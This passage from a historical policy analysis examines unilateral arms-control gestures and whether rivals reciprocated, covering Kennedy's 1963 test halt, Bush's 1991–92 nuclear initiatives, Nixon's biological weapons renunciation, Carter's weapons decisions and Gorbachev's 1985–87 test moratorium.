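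Some of these Soviet responses are weaker evidence than others. Moscow was already relying more on missiles, so it probably gave up little by ending bomber production. The United States had proposed the hotline before the speech, and ten days is a short time to negotiate such an agreement from scratch. Moscow also gave up little by printing the speech, but the Soviet government rarely gave a Western leader that kind of audience, and nobody in Washington had asked for it.

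By late October the exchange had slowed. Etzioni thought Washington was responsible because the administration feared that hopes in the West were rising too fast. An election year was approaching, and allies were objecting, West Germany most of all. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had complained bitterly to McNamara that Washington had not consulted his government about the treaty. If Etzioni is right, alliance and domestic politics slowed the exchange while Moscow was still responding.

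Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, says that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson, which would mean the exchange continued after Kennedy's death. Bunn's list of reciprocal steps from the period includes cuts in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and in front-line troops in Central Europe.

It is also unclear how far Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in the guide to Kennedy's papers, but one entry says that a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sent it, so Kennedy may never have read it. He could also have arrived at the same idea without Osgood, since the Soviet Union had announced a conditional halt to testing five years earlier.

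### Did the halt bring about the treaty?

Critics can reply that Kennedy gave up almost nothing by halting the tests. Both countries had just finished large test series, and Etzioni himself acknowledged that American scientists would need a year or more to digest the results. *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal State Department paper from 1963 found in the files of General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives critics a stronger argument. It says Kennedy announced the halt partly because officials expected the Soviet Union to start another atmospheric series soon, while the United States could not be ready until the summer of 1964. Its author was reconstructing events two months later, and notes that few people in the government had known of the decision in advance. But the explanation is plausible, and it makes the halt weak evidence of good faith,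 because a president who planned to exploit Soviet restraint would also have promised not to run tests that he couldn't run for a year.

A small concession can still draw a larger one in return. If Soviet scientists had an atmospheric series ready that summer, Khrushchev gave up more than Kennedy did by not testing. Kennedy's halt would also have made a new Soviet series more embarrassing, because the Soviet Union would have been the first to resume testing for the second time in two years. This potential embarrassment differs from the mechanism Osgood and Kydd describe, because it works through the rival's reputation even if the rival's trust doesn't change.

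Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy announced the halt, so the halt cannot be why he agreed. But he had not yet accepted a limited treaty. Burr and Montford write that he rejected one out of hand until the late spring of 1963. The April letter had discussed a full ban with inspections, and Kennedy's speech still named a full ban as the aim. The halt might explain why Khrushchev changed his position on a limited treaty.

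Khrushchev had other reasons to change his position. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and each wrote to the other about the need for progress on arms control. Yet in March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, and he still refused a limited ban. The crisis and the end of the two test series may have been necessary to change his mind, but for several months they were not enough.

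The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits the timing better. China was developing a bomb, and in July a Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at about the time Harriman was negotiating there. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to give up testing. At a Polish embassy reception, the wife of Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the American ambassador that the treaty would allow Moscow to call Beijing to account when it tested its first bomb. But Khrushchev ignored Harriman's hints about joint action against the Chinese programme, so he may have cared more about winning the argument with Beijing than about stopping its bomb.

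The arms race was also expensive. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev opened the talks by complaining that military spending limited economic resources and so shortened people's lives.

The best evidence that Kennedy's halt helped is that Khrushchev liked the speech announcing it. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he told Harriman on 26 July that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. But he was praising the speech as a whole, and he had good reason to be gracious because negotiators had initialled a treaty the day before. Kennedy announced the halt and the talks and called for a new attitude to the Soviet Union on the same morning, so the American record can't show which of the three made the difference.

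Soviet records could help show whether Kennedy's halt contributed to the limited ban. If the leadership chose the ban before he announced the halt on 10 June, the halt came too late to influence that decision. It is much more likely to have contributed if Khrushchev chose the ban afterwards and used Kennedy's pledge to overcome his generals' objections. Records of the Soviet test schedule would also help. If Moscow cancelled a planned series in June, that would be strong evidence of reciprocation, but if no tests were planned, neither side gave anything up.

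Mikhail Gorbachev's test halt of 1985, which the United States did not join, shows that stopping first is not enough on its own. In 1963, both leaders probably already wanted an agreement, and Kennedy's speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept the version that needed no inspectors. Both sides by then preferred joint restraint in the atmosphere to a joint buildup, and the halt probably did little to create that preference.

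### What Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs

The treaty was fairly popular. A week before the Moscow talks, Harris (1963) published a poll under the title *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, though the surviving copy is a reprint by Kennedy's own party. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were harder to persuade. In April they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could give the United States superiority in nuclear weapons. If they had testified against the treaty in the Senate, it would have failed.

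On 12 August they agreed to support it on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- well-maintained weapons laboratories, to keep the technology advancing
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities

Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price". The third safeguard was meant to protect against another sudden Soviet return to testing, like the one in September 1961. The government kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests until Congress ended the arrangement in 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total. Such spending can make restraint politically possible for a government that fears being caught unprepared. But the first safeguard turned a treaty meant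 to slow the arms race into a commitment to keep testing. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests in August, before the Senate had voted.

Soviet leaders had some reason to feel misled. The August memorandum discusses conversations in which American officials told the Soviet ambassador that the United States was ahead in tactical nuclear weapons and that an atmospheric treaty would let the Soviet Union catch up. It also mentions a possible tacit understanding that Washington would limit its underground testing unless it thought Moscow was testing too much. The memorandum leaves open whether anyone made that offer, but says that the Soviet side must see the safeguards as "a low blow". McNamara, meanwhile, assured Adenauer that under the treaty American atomic technology would stay permanently out of Soviet reach.

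According to official tallies that the two governments published in the 1990s, the United States carried out roughly 100 underground tests before the treaty and about 700 after it, while the Soviet Union carried out two before and nearly 500 after. Some of these tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, as the National Security Archive (2013) found in later documents, and the two governments avoided publicly criticizing each other over possible breaches.

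Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again after the treaty, which greatly reduced fallout. An American government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, so Kennedy's pledge, read literally, would have allowed the United States to resume testing. The treaty also let a member withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but the United States stayed in. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty did little to limit the superpower arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons because underground testing cost so much more.

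## The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

Kennedy's halt ended one kind of test but left both superpowers free to build more weapons. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush, like Kennedy, announced a step and invited Moscow to match it, but his step took thousands of existing warheads out of service. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were that announcement, Moscow's reply and a second exchange in January 1992. They dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons that armies, navies and air forces planned to use on the battlefield or at sea. As Bidgood and Revill note, there is still no treaty limiting these weapons.

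### Why Bush did not wait for a treaty

In July 1990, NATO leaders called for an American-Soviet agreement to remove nuclear artillery from Europe, so a treaty was the expected route, though probably a slow one. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991 after most of a decade of talks on long-range missiles and bombers.

On 19 August Soviet hardliners, who were holding Gorbachev in Crimea, attempted a coup that collapsed within three days. According to Corin, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces during the coup, and American officials were unsure who controlled the arsenal. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also looked likely to become independent with nuclear warheads on their soil. Officials worried most about tactical warheads, which were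 widely scattered and easier to carry off than long-range missile warheads. In early September Bush told his advisers to draft new proposals, and three weeks later he announced them on television.

The danger was real, though smaller than Washington thought. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, had tried to seize nuclear weapons and failed. The Soviet military shared the American worry and had been moving tactical warheads back to Russia since 1990. By Corin's account, it had already removed them from every other republic except the three that also held strategic weapons.

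Bush also had reasons to cut that were unrelated to the coup. A study for Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had found nuclear artillery expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were so accurate. Opposition to nuclear weapons was growing in Germany and South Korea, which hosted American warheads, and the federal deficit had reached $200 billion. The main resistance came from Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his civilian staff, who thought that weapons based near the front reassured allies, but Bush had made it clear that he would go ahead.

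### The four announcements

On 27 September 1991 Bush said the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) lists about 1,000 artillery rounds and 700 warheads for the short-range Lance missile in Europe, plus a combined 400 rounds and warheads in the United States. The Navy would remove every tactical nuclear weapon from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft. It destroyed about half of them and stored the rest, including all its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles.

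Bush also took strategic bombers off alert, along with the Minuteman II missiles that START would eliminate anyway. Bomber crews no longer stood ready to take off at short notice. He cancelled a new short-range missile for bombers and the mobile versions of two intercontinental missiles. He gave up little by cancelling them, because the Senate had voted against funding all three programmes earlier that month.

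None of these cuts depended on a Soviet response. Bush asked Moscow to destroy its own ground-launched tactical weapons, take the naval ones off its ships and submarines, keep its mobile missiles at their bases and stop developing long-range missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). Only his proposals for talks and for an agreement on MIRVs needed Soviet consent.

Gorbachev had a few hours' warning of Bush's broadcast. An American diplomat briefed him that morning, and Bush telephoned him before it aired. Eight days later, on 5 October, an American team landed in Moscow to argue for a positive reply, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave the team's leader the text of the speech Gorbachev would deliver that evening.

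Gorbachev promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines. Bush had asked him to destroy the air-defence warheads too, but Gorbachev offered to store them and destroy only a "portion". He matched the American withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons from ships, submarines and naval aircraft. He took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, 134 of them with MIRVs, and cancelled a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers. He confined his rail-mobile missiles to their bases but made no such promise for the road-mobile ones, and he did not answer Bush's proposal on MIRVs.

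Gorbachev went further than Bush in some ways. He retired three more missile submarines, promised to cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START allowed, and stopped nuclear tests for a year. Some of these steps conceded less than they seemed to. START would have required him to retire the submarines anyway, and Koch doubts that the Soviet Union could have sustained 6,000 warheads. Gorbachev also took Soviet bombers off alert, but they had not routinely been on alert. According to a declassified American analysis posted by The Black Vault, some of the 503 missiles he took off alert had already been deactivated.

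Gorbachev made two offers that depended on the United States doing the same. The first was to destroy all naval tactical weapons, and the second was to move the nuclear weapons of front-line air units into central storage. The second offer would have removed the last American warheads from Europe, which neither Washington nor most of its allies would accept. Koch thinks Soviet leaders probably expected both offers to fail.

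Bush began the second exchange on 28 January 1992, this time with strategic weapons only. He ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and the newest submarine warhead, capped B-2 bomber production at 20 aircraft, cancelled what remained of the small intercontinental missile programme and stopped buying advanced cruise missiles. He then made an explicitly conditional offer. If Russia eliminated all its land-based missiles with MIRVs, the United States would scrap its Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each Minuteman and cut its submarine warheads by about a third.

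Russian President Boris Yeltsin replied the next day, a month after Russia had succeeded the Soviet Union. He ended production of two bomber types and of existing long-range cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships. He also promised to reach the START ceiling in three years instead of seven, and said Russia had halved its missile submarine patrols. Washington rejected his proposals for matching steps, which included ending those patrols and eliminating anti-satellite weapons.

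Yeltsin also specified what share of each type of tactical weapon Russia would destroy, which Gorbachev had left vague. The combined tactical pledges were:

| Type of tactical weapon | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery, short-range missiles, mines | Destroy all, about 2,100 warheads | Destroy all |
| Naval | Withdraw all, destroy about half | Withdraw all, destroy one third |
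| Air defence | No separate pledge | Store all, destroy half |
| Carried by aircraft | Bombs in Europe reportedly cut from about 1,400 to 700 | Destroy half |

The American figure for bombs comes from press reports of a decision NATO made three weeks after Bush's first speech. Sokov and Potter describe a deeper cut, of about two-thirds in the gravity bomb stockpile, and treat it as part of the initiative itself.

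### How many warheads went

The American total is the most reliable figure. Koch reports that the United States had 21,392 nuclear warheads of all kinds in December 1990 and 10,979 in December 1994, a drop of nearly 49%, which she rounds to 50%. The stockpile did not fall by as much in any other period of that length. She credits the initiatives with most of the reduction, though the Army had already been retiring some systems.

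Corin cites estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University for tactical weapons alone. The American stock fell by 77%, from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet stock was between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991, and Russia had about 3,590 left in 2001, a fall of between 76% and 83%. The uncertainty in the Soviet starting figure, 6,700 warheads, is almost as large as the American tactical stock in 1991.

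Estimates of the combined cut vary for the same reason. Corin gives perhaps 17,000 withdrawn warheads, which matches the low end of Handler's range. Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000, more than the roughly 23,600 implied by the high end. Even the American data have gaps. Washington had said it would destroy its whole stock of 850 Lance warheads, but later documents showed it had dismantled 1,170.

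The surviving weapons also ended up in fewer places. The United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea by July 1992, and Russia had brought home all tactical warheads from the other former Soviet republics by spring 1992. For a president worried about theft, this consolidation mattered as much as the number of weapons destroyed. A complete withdrawal is also easier to confirm than a cut of "one third", because it depends only on whether any foreign warheads remain in a country. The cut can't be assessed without knowing the original total.

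### Promises without a baseline

Each government's commitments were political, with no legal force and no agreed way to check them. After Gorbachev's speech the two sides agreed to exchange periodic progress reports. The first were detailed, but the Russian reports became less and less informative, and the reporting eventually stopped. From 1997 the parties shared percentages through a new NATO-Russia council. This sharing ended in 1999 after the war in Kosovo.

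The two sides also disagreed about what they had promised. American officials took "central storage" to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the warheads. Russian officials meant storage under the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the defence ministry that looks after nuclear weapons, and many of its depots were at operational bases. Russia could therefore have kept warheads a short drive from its submarines without breaking the promise as Moscow understood it. In 2007 the head of the directorate, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said Russia could put the warheads back on ships and submarines "if necessary".

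Russian statements about progress are hard to reconcile. At a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2000, Russia reported that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. In 2004 it said that the work was "almost complete" and that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%. Six months later it said it no longer considered itself bound. Verkhovtsev announced in 2007 that Russia had finished destroying its ground-launched warheads, the one category still incomplete in 2004. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia probably fulfilled its pledges two or three years after saying it was no longer bound by them, and about four years after the United States finished in 2003.

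According to Koch, American doubts about Russian compliance became serious within a year or two of the announcements. Nobody outside the Russian government could settle them, because neither side had declared how many warheads it started with. Verkhovtsev said that the pledges required a cut of only 64% and that Russia's 75% cut therefore exceeded them. But in November 1991 the CIA had estimated that fulfilling Gorbachev's pledges alone would mean destroying almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads, according to an excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media. If the CIA was right, Russia had done only roughly what it promised. Declaring a starting total in 1991 would have narrowed this argument considerably, although inspectors would still have had to confirm the figure.

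In his reply to Bush, Gorbachev proposed going beyond declarations and negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. Sokov and Potter say the United States was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union collapsed shortly afterwards.

### Reciprocation or parallel self-interest?

Sceptics argue that both countries would have made the same cuts without any announcements. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to dismantle would have become obsolete and been scrapped anyway. Both countries had largely finished their military buildups, and the Soviet economy was failing. Eleven days after Gorbachev's speech, a Soviet official calculated that the measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

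The pattern of acceptances and refusals supports the sceptics. Each government accepted most of the requests that suited it and refused those that would have meant giving up something it valued. The Americans kept their bombs in Europe and their stored naval weapons. Gorbachev did not take up the proposal on MIRVs, which were central to the Soviet missile force.

Washington preferred to cut its nuclear artillery whether or not Moscow did the same, so its preferences don't fit the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game or deadlock. This also made Bush's offer a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because even a president planning to exploit Soviet weakness would have scrapped shells that his generals considered obsolete. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior Soviet officials doubted the offer was genuine and had to be talked into a positive reply.

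But self-interest doesn't explain why Gorbachev replied in eight days, or why his list followed Bush's so closely. A divided Soviet leadership also probably wouldn't have agreed on cuts this large that autumn without an American offer to answer. The exchange may also have helped Moscow with the republics. Koch suggests that they would have been reluctant to hand over warheads that simply enlarged Russia's arsenal, and more willing if Russia was going to destroy them as part of an arrangement with the United States. If so, each side had its own reasons to cut, but the Soviet side could cut faster because the Americans were cutting too.

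It is unclear which side was reciprocating. According to the National Security Archive's *1991 nuclear pullback sparked US Soviet arms race in reverse*, Bush's initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush did not want to match Gorbachev's pause in testing and told him that the United States was reluctant to stop, but members of Congress from both parties took up the Soviet pause and passed a one-year halt, which Bush signed in October 1992. The United States was still observing a moratorium when Bidgood and Revill wrote in 2026. The testing halt is the clearest case of reciprocation in the episode, because the American government had to change its policy to match the Soviet step.

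The conditions for reciprocal cuts were exceptionally good. The two governments had just signed START and had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so they did not need the long series of small steps that Osgood prescribed for hostile states. Both militaries had weapons they could do without and wanted Soviet warheads in safe hands. The Soviet collapse added urgency and weakened the people who might have objected. A government that announced a large cut and asked a secure and hostile rival to follow would have little reason to expect a matching response in eight days.

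### Did Washington give away its leverage?

Critics of the initiatives can point out that Russia has kept far more tactical weapons than the United States, at least ten times as many by Cooper's count, and that Washington has little of its own to trade for them. In 1991 Washington had thousands of warheads that Moscow wanted out of Europe, and the Soviet leader was eager for Western goodwill. A negotiator might have asked for equal numbers, or at least for inspections, before giving up the warheads.

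Handler's estimates don't support the claim that the initiatives created this imbalance. The Soviet Union had 2.1 to 3 times as many tactical warheads as the United States in 1991, and Russia had about 2.1 times as many in 2001. Sokov and Potter's higher figure of about 5,000 Russian warheads, which probably includes retired ones awaiting dismantlement, makes the 2001 ratio 3. With either figure, the ratio had hardly changed, while the gap had shrunk from at least 7,800 warheads to between 1,900 and 3,300. Most of the difference between these ratios and Cooper's must come from later American cuts or different ways of counting.

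The artillery shells were also poor bargaining chips. A weapon works as a bargaining chip only if the rival believes its owner will otherwise keep it, and Soviet diplomats could read in the newspapers that NATO allies were resisting new ground-launched weapons and that the Senate was cutting funds. The nuclear Tomahawks were a better chip. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to eliminate all sea-based tactical weapons, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the Tomahawk warheads in storage. Washington kept them for 19 years, until the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them, and received nothing in return. Koch says the retirement was "definitely not a reciprocal action".

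The main argument for Bush's choice is that a treaty would have taken too long. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, less than twelve weeks after his speech, and negotiators could hardly have finished a treaty on thousands of small, concealable warheads by then. During the talks, commanders in Ukraine or Kazakhstan might have come under new governments with their own views on what to do with the weapons. Delay might also have given Soviet officials a reason to keep warheads as bargaining chips.

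Bush's conditional offer of January 1992 led to START II within a year, so a quick treaty with Russia was possible. But START II could borrow START's procedures for counting missiles, while nobody had agreed procedures for counting tactical warheads. START II also never entered into force, whereas the two governments did destroy warheads under political promises alone.

The criticism is stronger when applied to what Washington did after 5 October. Bush could have carried out his cuts at once and also accepted Gorbachev's offer to negotiate a verifiable treaty. The cuts would have left him less to trade, but he still had the bombs in Europe and the stored Tomahawks. Moscow might have refused to open its depots anyway, since Gorbachev was already guarded when the Americans proposed talks on warhead security. Still, Washington would have risked little by asking for a baseline count, and Russia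 was probably more likely to agree to one then than at any other time.

The American officials Koch interviewed all called the initiatives a success. They had been willing to make the cuts alone, so even incomplete Russian cuts were a gain. They were judging their own work, but their reasoning holds for weapons they wanted to scrap anyway, though it would not for a weapon the United States needed as long as Russia kept its own.

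### Later attempts to do without treaties

Presidents have since tried to repeat the method, partly because it avoids a vote in the Senate. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that the United States would cut its strategic arsenal by two-thirds and proposed that they skip a formal agreement. Putin was willing to match the cut but wanted a treaty. The treaty they signed in 2002 was so short that it resembled a joint statement, and it had no verification provisions of its own.

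In 2013 Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration lowering the limit on strategic warheads by about a third, to 1,000. Moscow refused to discuss lower numbers without also addressing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. When the Senate approved the New START treaty in 2010, it required the president to seek a verifiable agreement on tactical weapons. Koch reads this requirement as opposition to another round of unilateral cuts.

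Koch thinks the initiatives will almost certainly remain unique. She reports that many Russian officials regard them as a reminder of a time when their country was weak, which would make a similar invitation harder for Moscow to accept. Sokov and Potter are more hopeful about modest parallel pledges, such as keeping aircraft transponders switched on over the Baltic. They point out that the cuts went deeper than those of any treaty and survived the later decline in relations. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry declared the initiatives "fully relevant", fourteen years after Moscow said it was no longer bound by them.

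## Unilateral steps that drew no answer

Moscow answered President Bush's offer of September 1991 with a matching list within eight days. Critics of moving first can point to earlier steps that achieved much less. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, cancelled a bomber in 1977 and postponed a new warhead in 1978. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and held off for a year and a half, but the United States did not join it.

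### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and would limit its research to defence. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists two lethal bacteria (anthrax and tularaemia), three incapacitating microbes and two toxins in the Army's working arsenal. After 25 years of development, the Army had loaded them into cluster bomblets and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal.

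Nixon asked very little of Moscow. He endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological weapons and said he hoped other nations would follow. Bidgood and Revill found no sign that Washington and Moscow had discussed the decision beforehand.

Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons were mostly military. The President's Science Advisory Committee had concluded that the weapons acted slowly, did not store well and had unpredictable effects, so they were of little use on a battlefield. The United States could use nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it kept its chemical weapons. Officials also worried that biological weapons would spread, because the CIA had reported in 1964 that many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some. In addition, 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy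 and an end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

The Soviet Union's public response was encouraging. It had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that it might accept a separate treaty on biological weapons. By March 1971 it had submitted its own draft. On 5 August 1971 the two governments put forward identical texts, and they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Meanwhile the United States destroyed its stockpiles and converted its facilities to other uses, and the Soviet health minister accepted an American invitation to visit one of them.

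At the end of 1971, less than five months after the identical drafts, the Central Committee secretly approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The programme violated the treaty once it came into force in March 1975, and Soviet officials lied about the programme for decades. It remains unclear when, or even whether, Russia fully closed it.

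The treaty offered no good way to catch violators. The British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Neither government cared much about the subject. They seem to have used the talks mainly as a step towards agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defence, and Nixon privately dismissed the treaty.

Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to gain an advantage while the Americans disarmed, or they may not have believed that the Americans were disarming. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would have rejected American assurances whatever proof Washington offered. By his account, the military's estimate of *p* in the assurance game was close to zero, and even a tour of a converted laboratory would not have raised it. The treaty's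 lack of inspections doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Moscow disliked foreign inspectors on principle and might not have demanded inspections even if it distrusted the Americans. CISSM also traces the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, General Staff officers and defence industry officials, who had careers to protect whatever the Americans did.

The United States probably lost little by renouncing weapons that its own advisers thought nearly useless, but it lost more by accepting a treaty it could not verify. Osgood expected a rival's matching steps to build trust, but in this case the rival signed the treaty while hiding a buildup. Nixon's decision looks sensible even in hindsight, but the case shows that a public response does not prove restraint.

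### Carter's bomber and neutron bomb, 1977 and 1978

Jimmy Carter inherited the B-1, a new strategic bomber, when he took office in January 1977. Within weeks, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* recommended buying five of the aircraft in the next budget instead of eight, which would save $280 million. It also recommended deferring full-scale development of the MX, a large intercontinental missile, to save another $160 million. In June Carter cancelled production of the B-1.

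Carter chose to rely on cruise missiles instead, which older bombers could launch from a safe distance. Brown had at first leaned towards the B-1. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* quotes him saying that a manned bomber "complicates the other side's problems", though he also asked how much that was worth compared with other ways to spend the money. Carter asked Moscow for nothing in return for the cancellation. It was hardly an initiative by Osgood's rules, because Carter had not presented it as part of a peace policy or said what response he would welcome. Soviet planners also had little reason to feel safer, since they now had to prepare for thousands of small missiles that were hard to detect.

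The neutron bomb comes closer to a real test. This small thermonuclear warhead produced less blast and more radiation than an ordinary one, so that NATO could kill the crews of advancing Soviet tanks with less damage to nearby German towns. *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015) concludes that Carter deferred production because he thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages.

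When Carter announced the deferral in April 1978, he said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint in conventional and nuclear forces. He did not say how much restraint would be enough, or by when. Later that month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised not to produce neutron weapons unless the United States did. Carter dismissed the promise as meaningless, because the Soviet Union had the larger tank force and little use for a weapon designed to stop tanks. The promise resembled Carter's own step but required Moscow to give up almost nothing, and Moscow kept modernising the forces that actually worried NATO. In 1981 President Reagan ordered production of the neutron bomb and revived the B-1.

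Critics of unilateral restraint still repeat Brown's later summary of the record. *Engineer Memoirs*, a U.S. Army oral history, quotes it as "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." The official interviewed there supports it with figures from before Carter took office. The United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to build 1,600 missiles and 62 submarines.

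Those figures leave out warheads. From 1970 the United States was fitting many of its missiles with several warheads each, so its arsenal kept growing after the number of launchers stopped growing. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would not have seen restraint. The United States also had not offered the launcher freeze as the first move in an exchange.

Brown's remark also offers only limited support for building bargaining chips. If Moscow kept building regardless of what Washington did, an American buildup would not have stopped it either. Soviet leaders said they were only reacting to the United States. According to a CIA paper from the early 1980s, they described particular weapons, such as the Typhoon submarine, as responses to American ones. The paper rejects this account because it ignores Soviet budgets, production rates and research.

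The Soviet buildup was less relentless than the remark suggests. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, told Congress that Soviet military spending had risen by 5% a year for a decade. But according to a press report from the debate over the 1984 budget, kept by the Reagan Library, CIA analysts were estimating much slower growth since 1979, and some thought spending might not be growing at all. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, reports a similar view, that Moscow had capped the growth before Gorbachev came to power. American spending was rising in the early 1980s, so the slowdown doesn't fit a simple pattern of action and reaction. Soviet procurement in these years seems to have depended more on Soviet plans and money than on what Washington built or cancelled.

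### Gorbachev's test halt, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev made a much clearer offer. On 10 June 1985, three months after taking office, he wrote to Reagan proposing a moratorium on all nuclear tests. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States joined it.

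The United States did not join the Soviet halt in nuclear testing, but Gorbachev extended it in January, May and August 1986 and again in January 1987. He ended it after an American test that February. The Soviet Union had gone nineteen months without a test, by Bidgood and Revill's count, while the United States had carried out more than twenty.

American officials remembered the moratorium of 1958, which Khrushchev broke in 1961. Jack Matlock, a Reagan adviser who became ambassador to Moscow, wrote that they were determined "never to be taken in again". They disliked any halt without verification. The timing also made them suspicious. Reagan was in the middle of a large nuclear modernisation programme that he had begun in 1981. Soviet modernisation had started in the late 1970s and slowed down, with only one new strategic missile programme begun in the 1980s. Some American policymakers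 also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that the United States could not catch up if it stopped.

Many in Washington also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hinder the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. They were at least partly right. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explains how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons. The offer could still have been sincere, since a government can want an agreement partly because it would restrict the other side. But the potential harm to the Initiative gave the Reagan administration a reason to think that a Soviet leader with hostile intentions would have made the same offer.

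The way Gorbachev announced the halt did not help its chances of an answer. Reagan received the letter only a day before Soviet television and the TASS news agency announced the decision, and one of his advisers called it a "grandstand call". Matlock thought such quick publication was typical of offers that the Soviets did not expect to lead to agreement. US officials behaved similarly. After reading the letter, they hurried to publish an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, so that it would appear before Gorbachev's announcement. TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

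More notice or more courtesy would probably not have persuaded the United States to join the moratorium. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". He preferred testing by both sides to testing by neither, which in game theory terms is deadlock on testing. Even perfect trust in Gorbachev would not have changed that preference. The invitation to Nevada was consistent with that preference because it was meant to help verify two unratified treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions but still allowed smaller ones.

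The halt did have some later effects. American and Soviet experts on testing met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the governments agreed to start full negotiations. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site, and later that year they measured explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Both governments ratified the two treaties in 1990. Bidgood and Revill think the halt helped by putting limits on testing back on the agenda.

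Reagan also deserves some of the credit, because at the United Nations in September 1984, before Gorbachev was in power, he had proposed exchanging visits to test sites. Tong Zhao, in a comment published with their study, praises the Reagan administration for raising the technical obstacles to a ban instead of simply refusing. Moscow eventually got cooperation on the American proposal, but the joint halt it had asked for came years later.

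The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, whom Bidgood and Revill quote, found that Gorbachev's halt also improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few officials. Osgood expected pressure to build through roughly these groups, but the goodwill was not enough to change American policy in nineteen months.

### The troop cuts of December 1988

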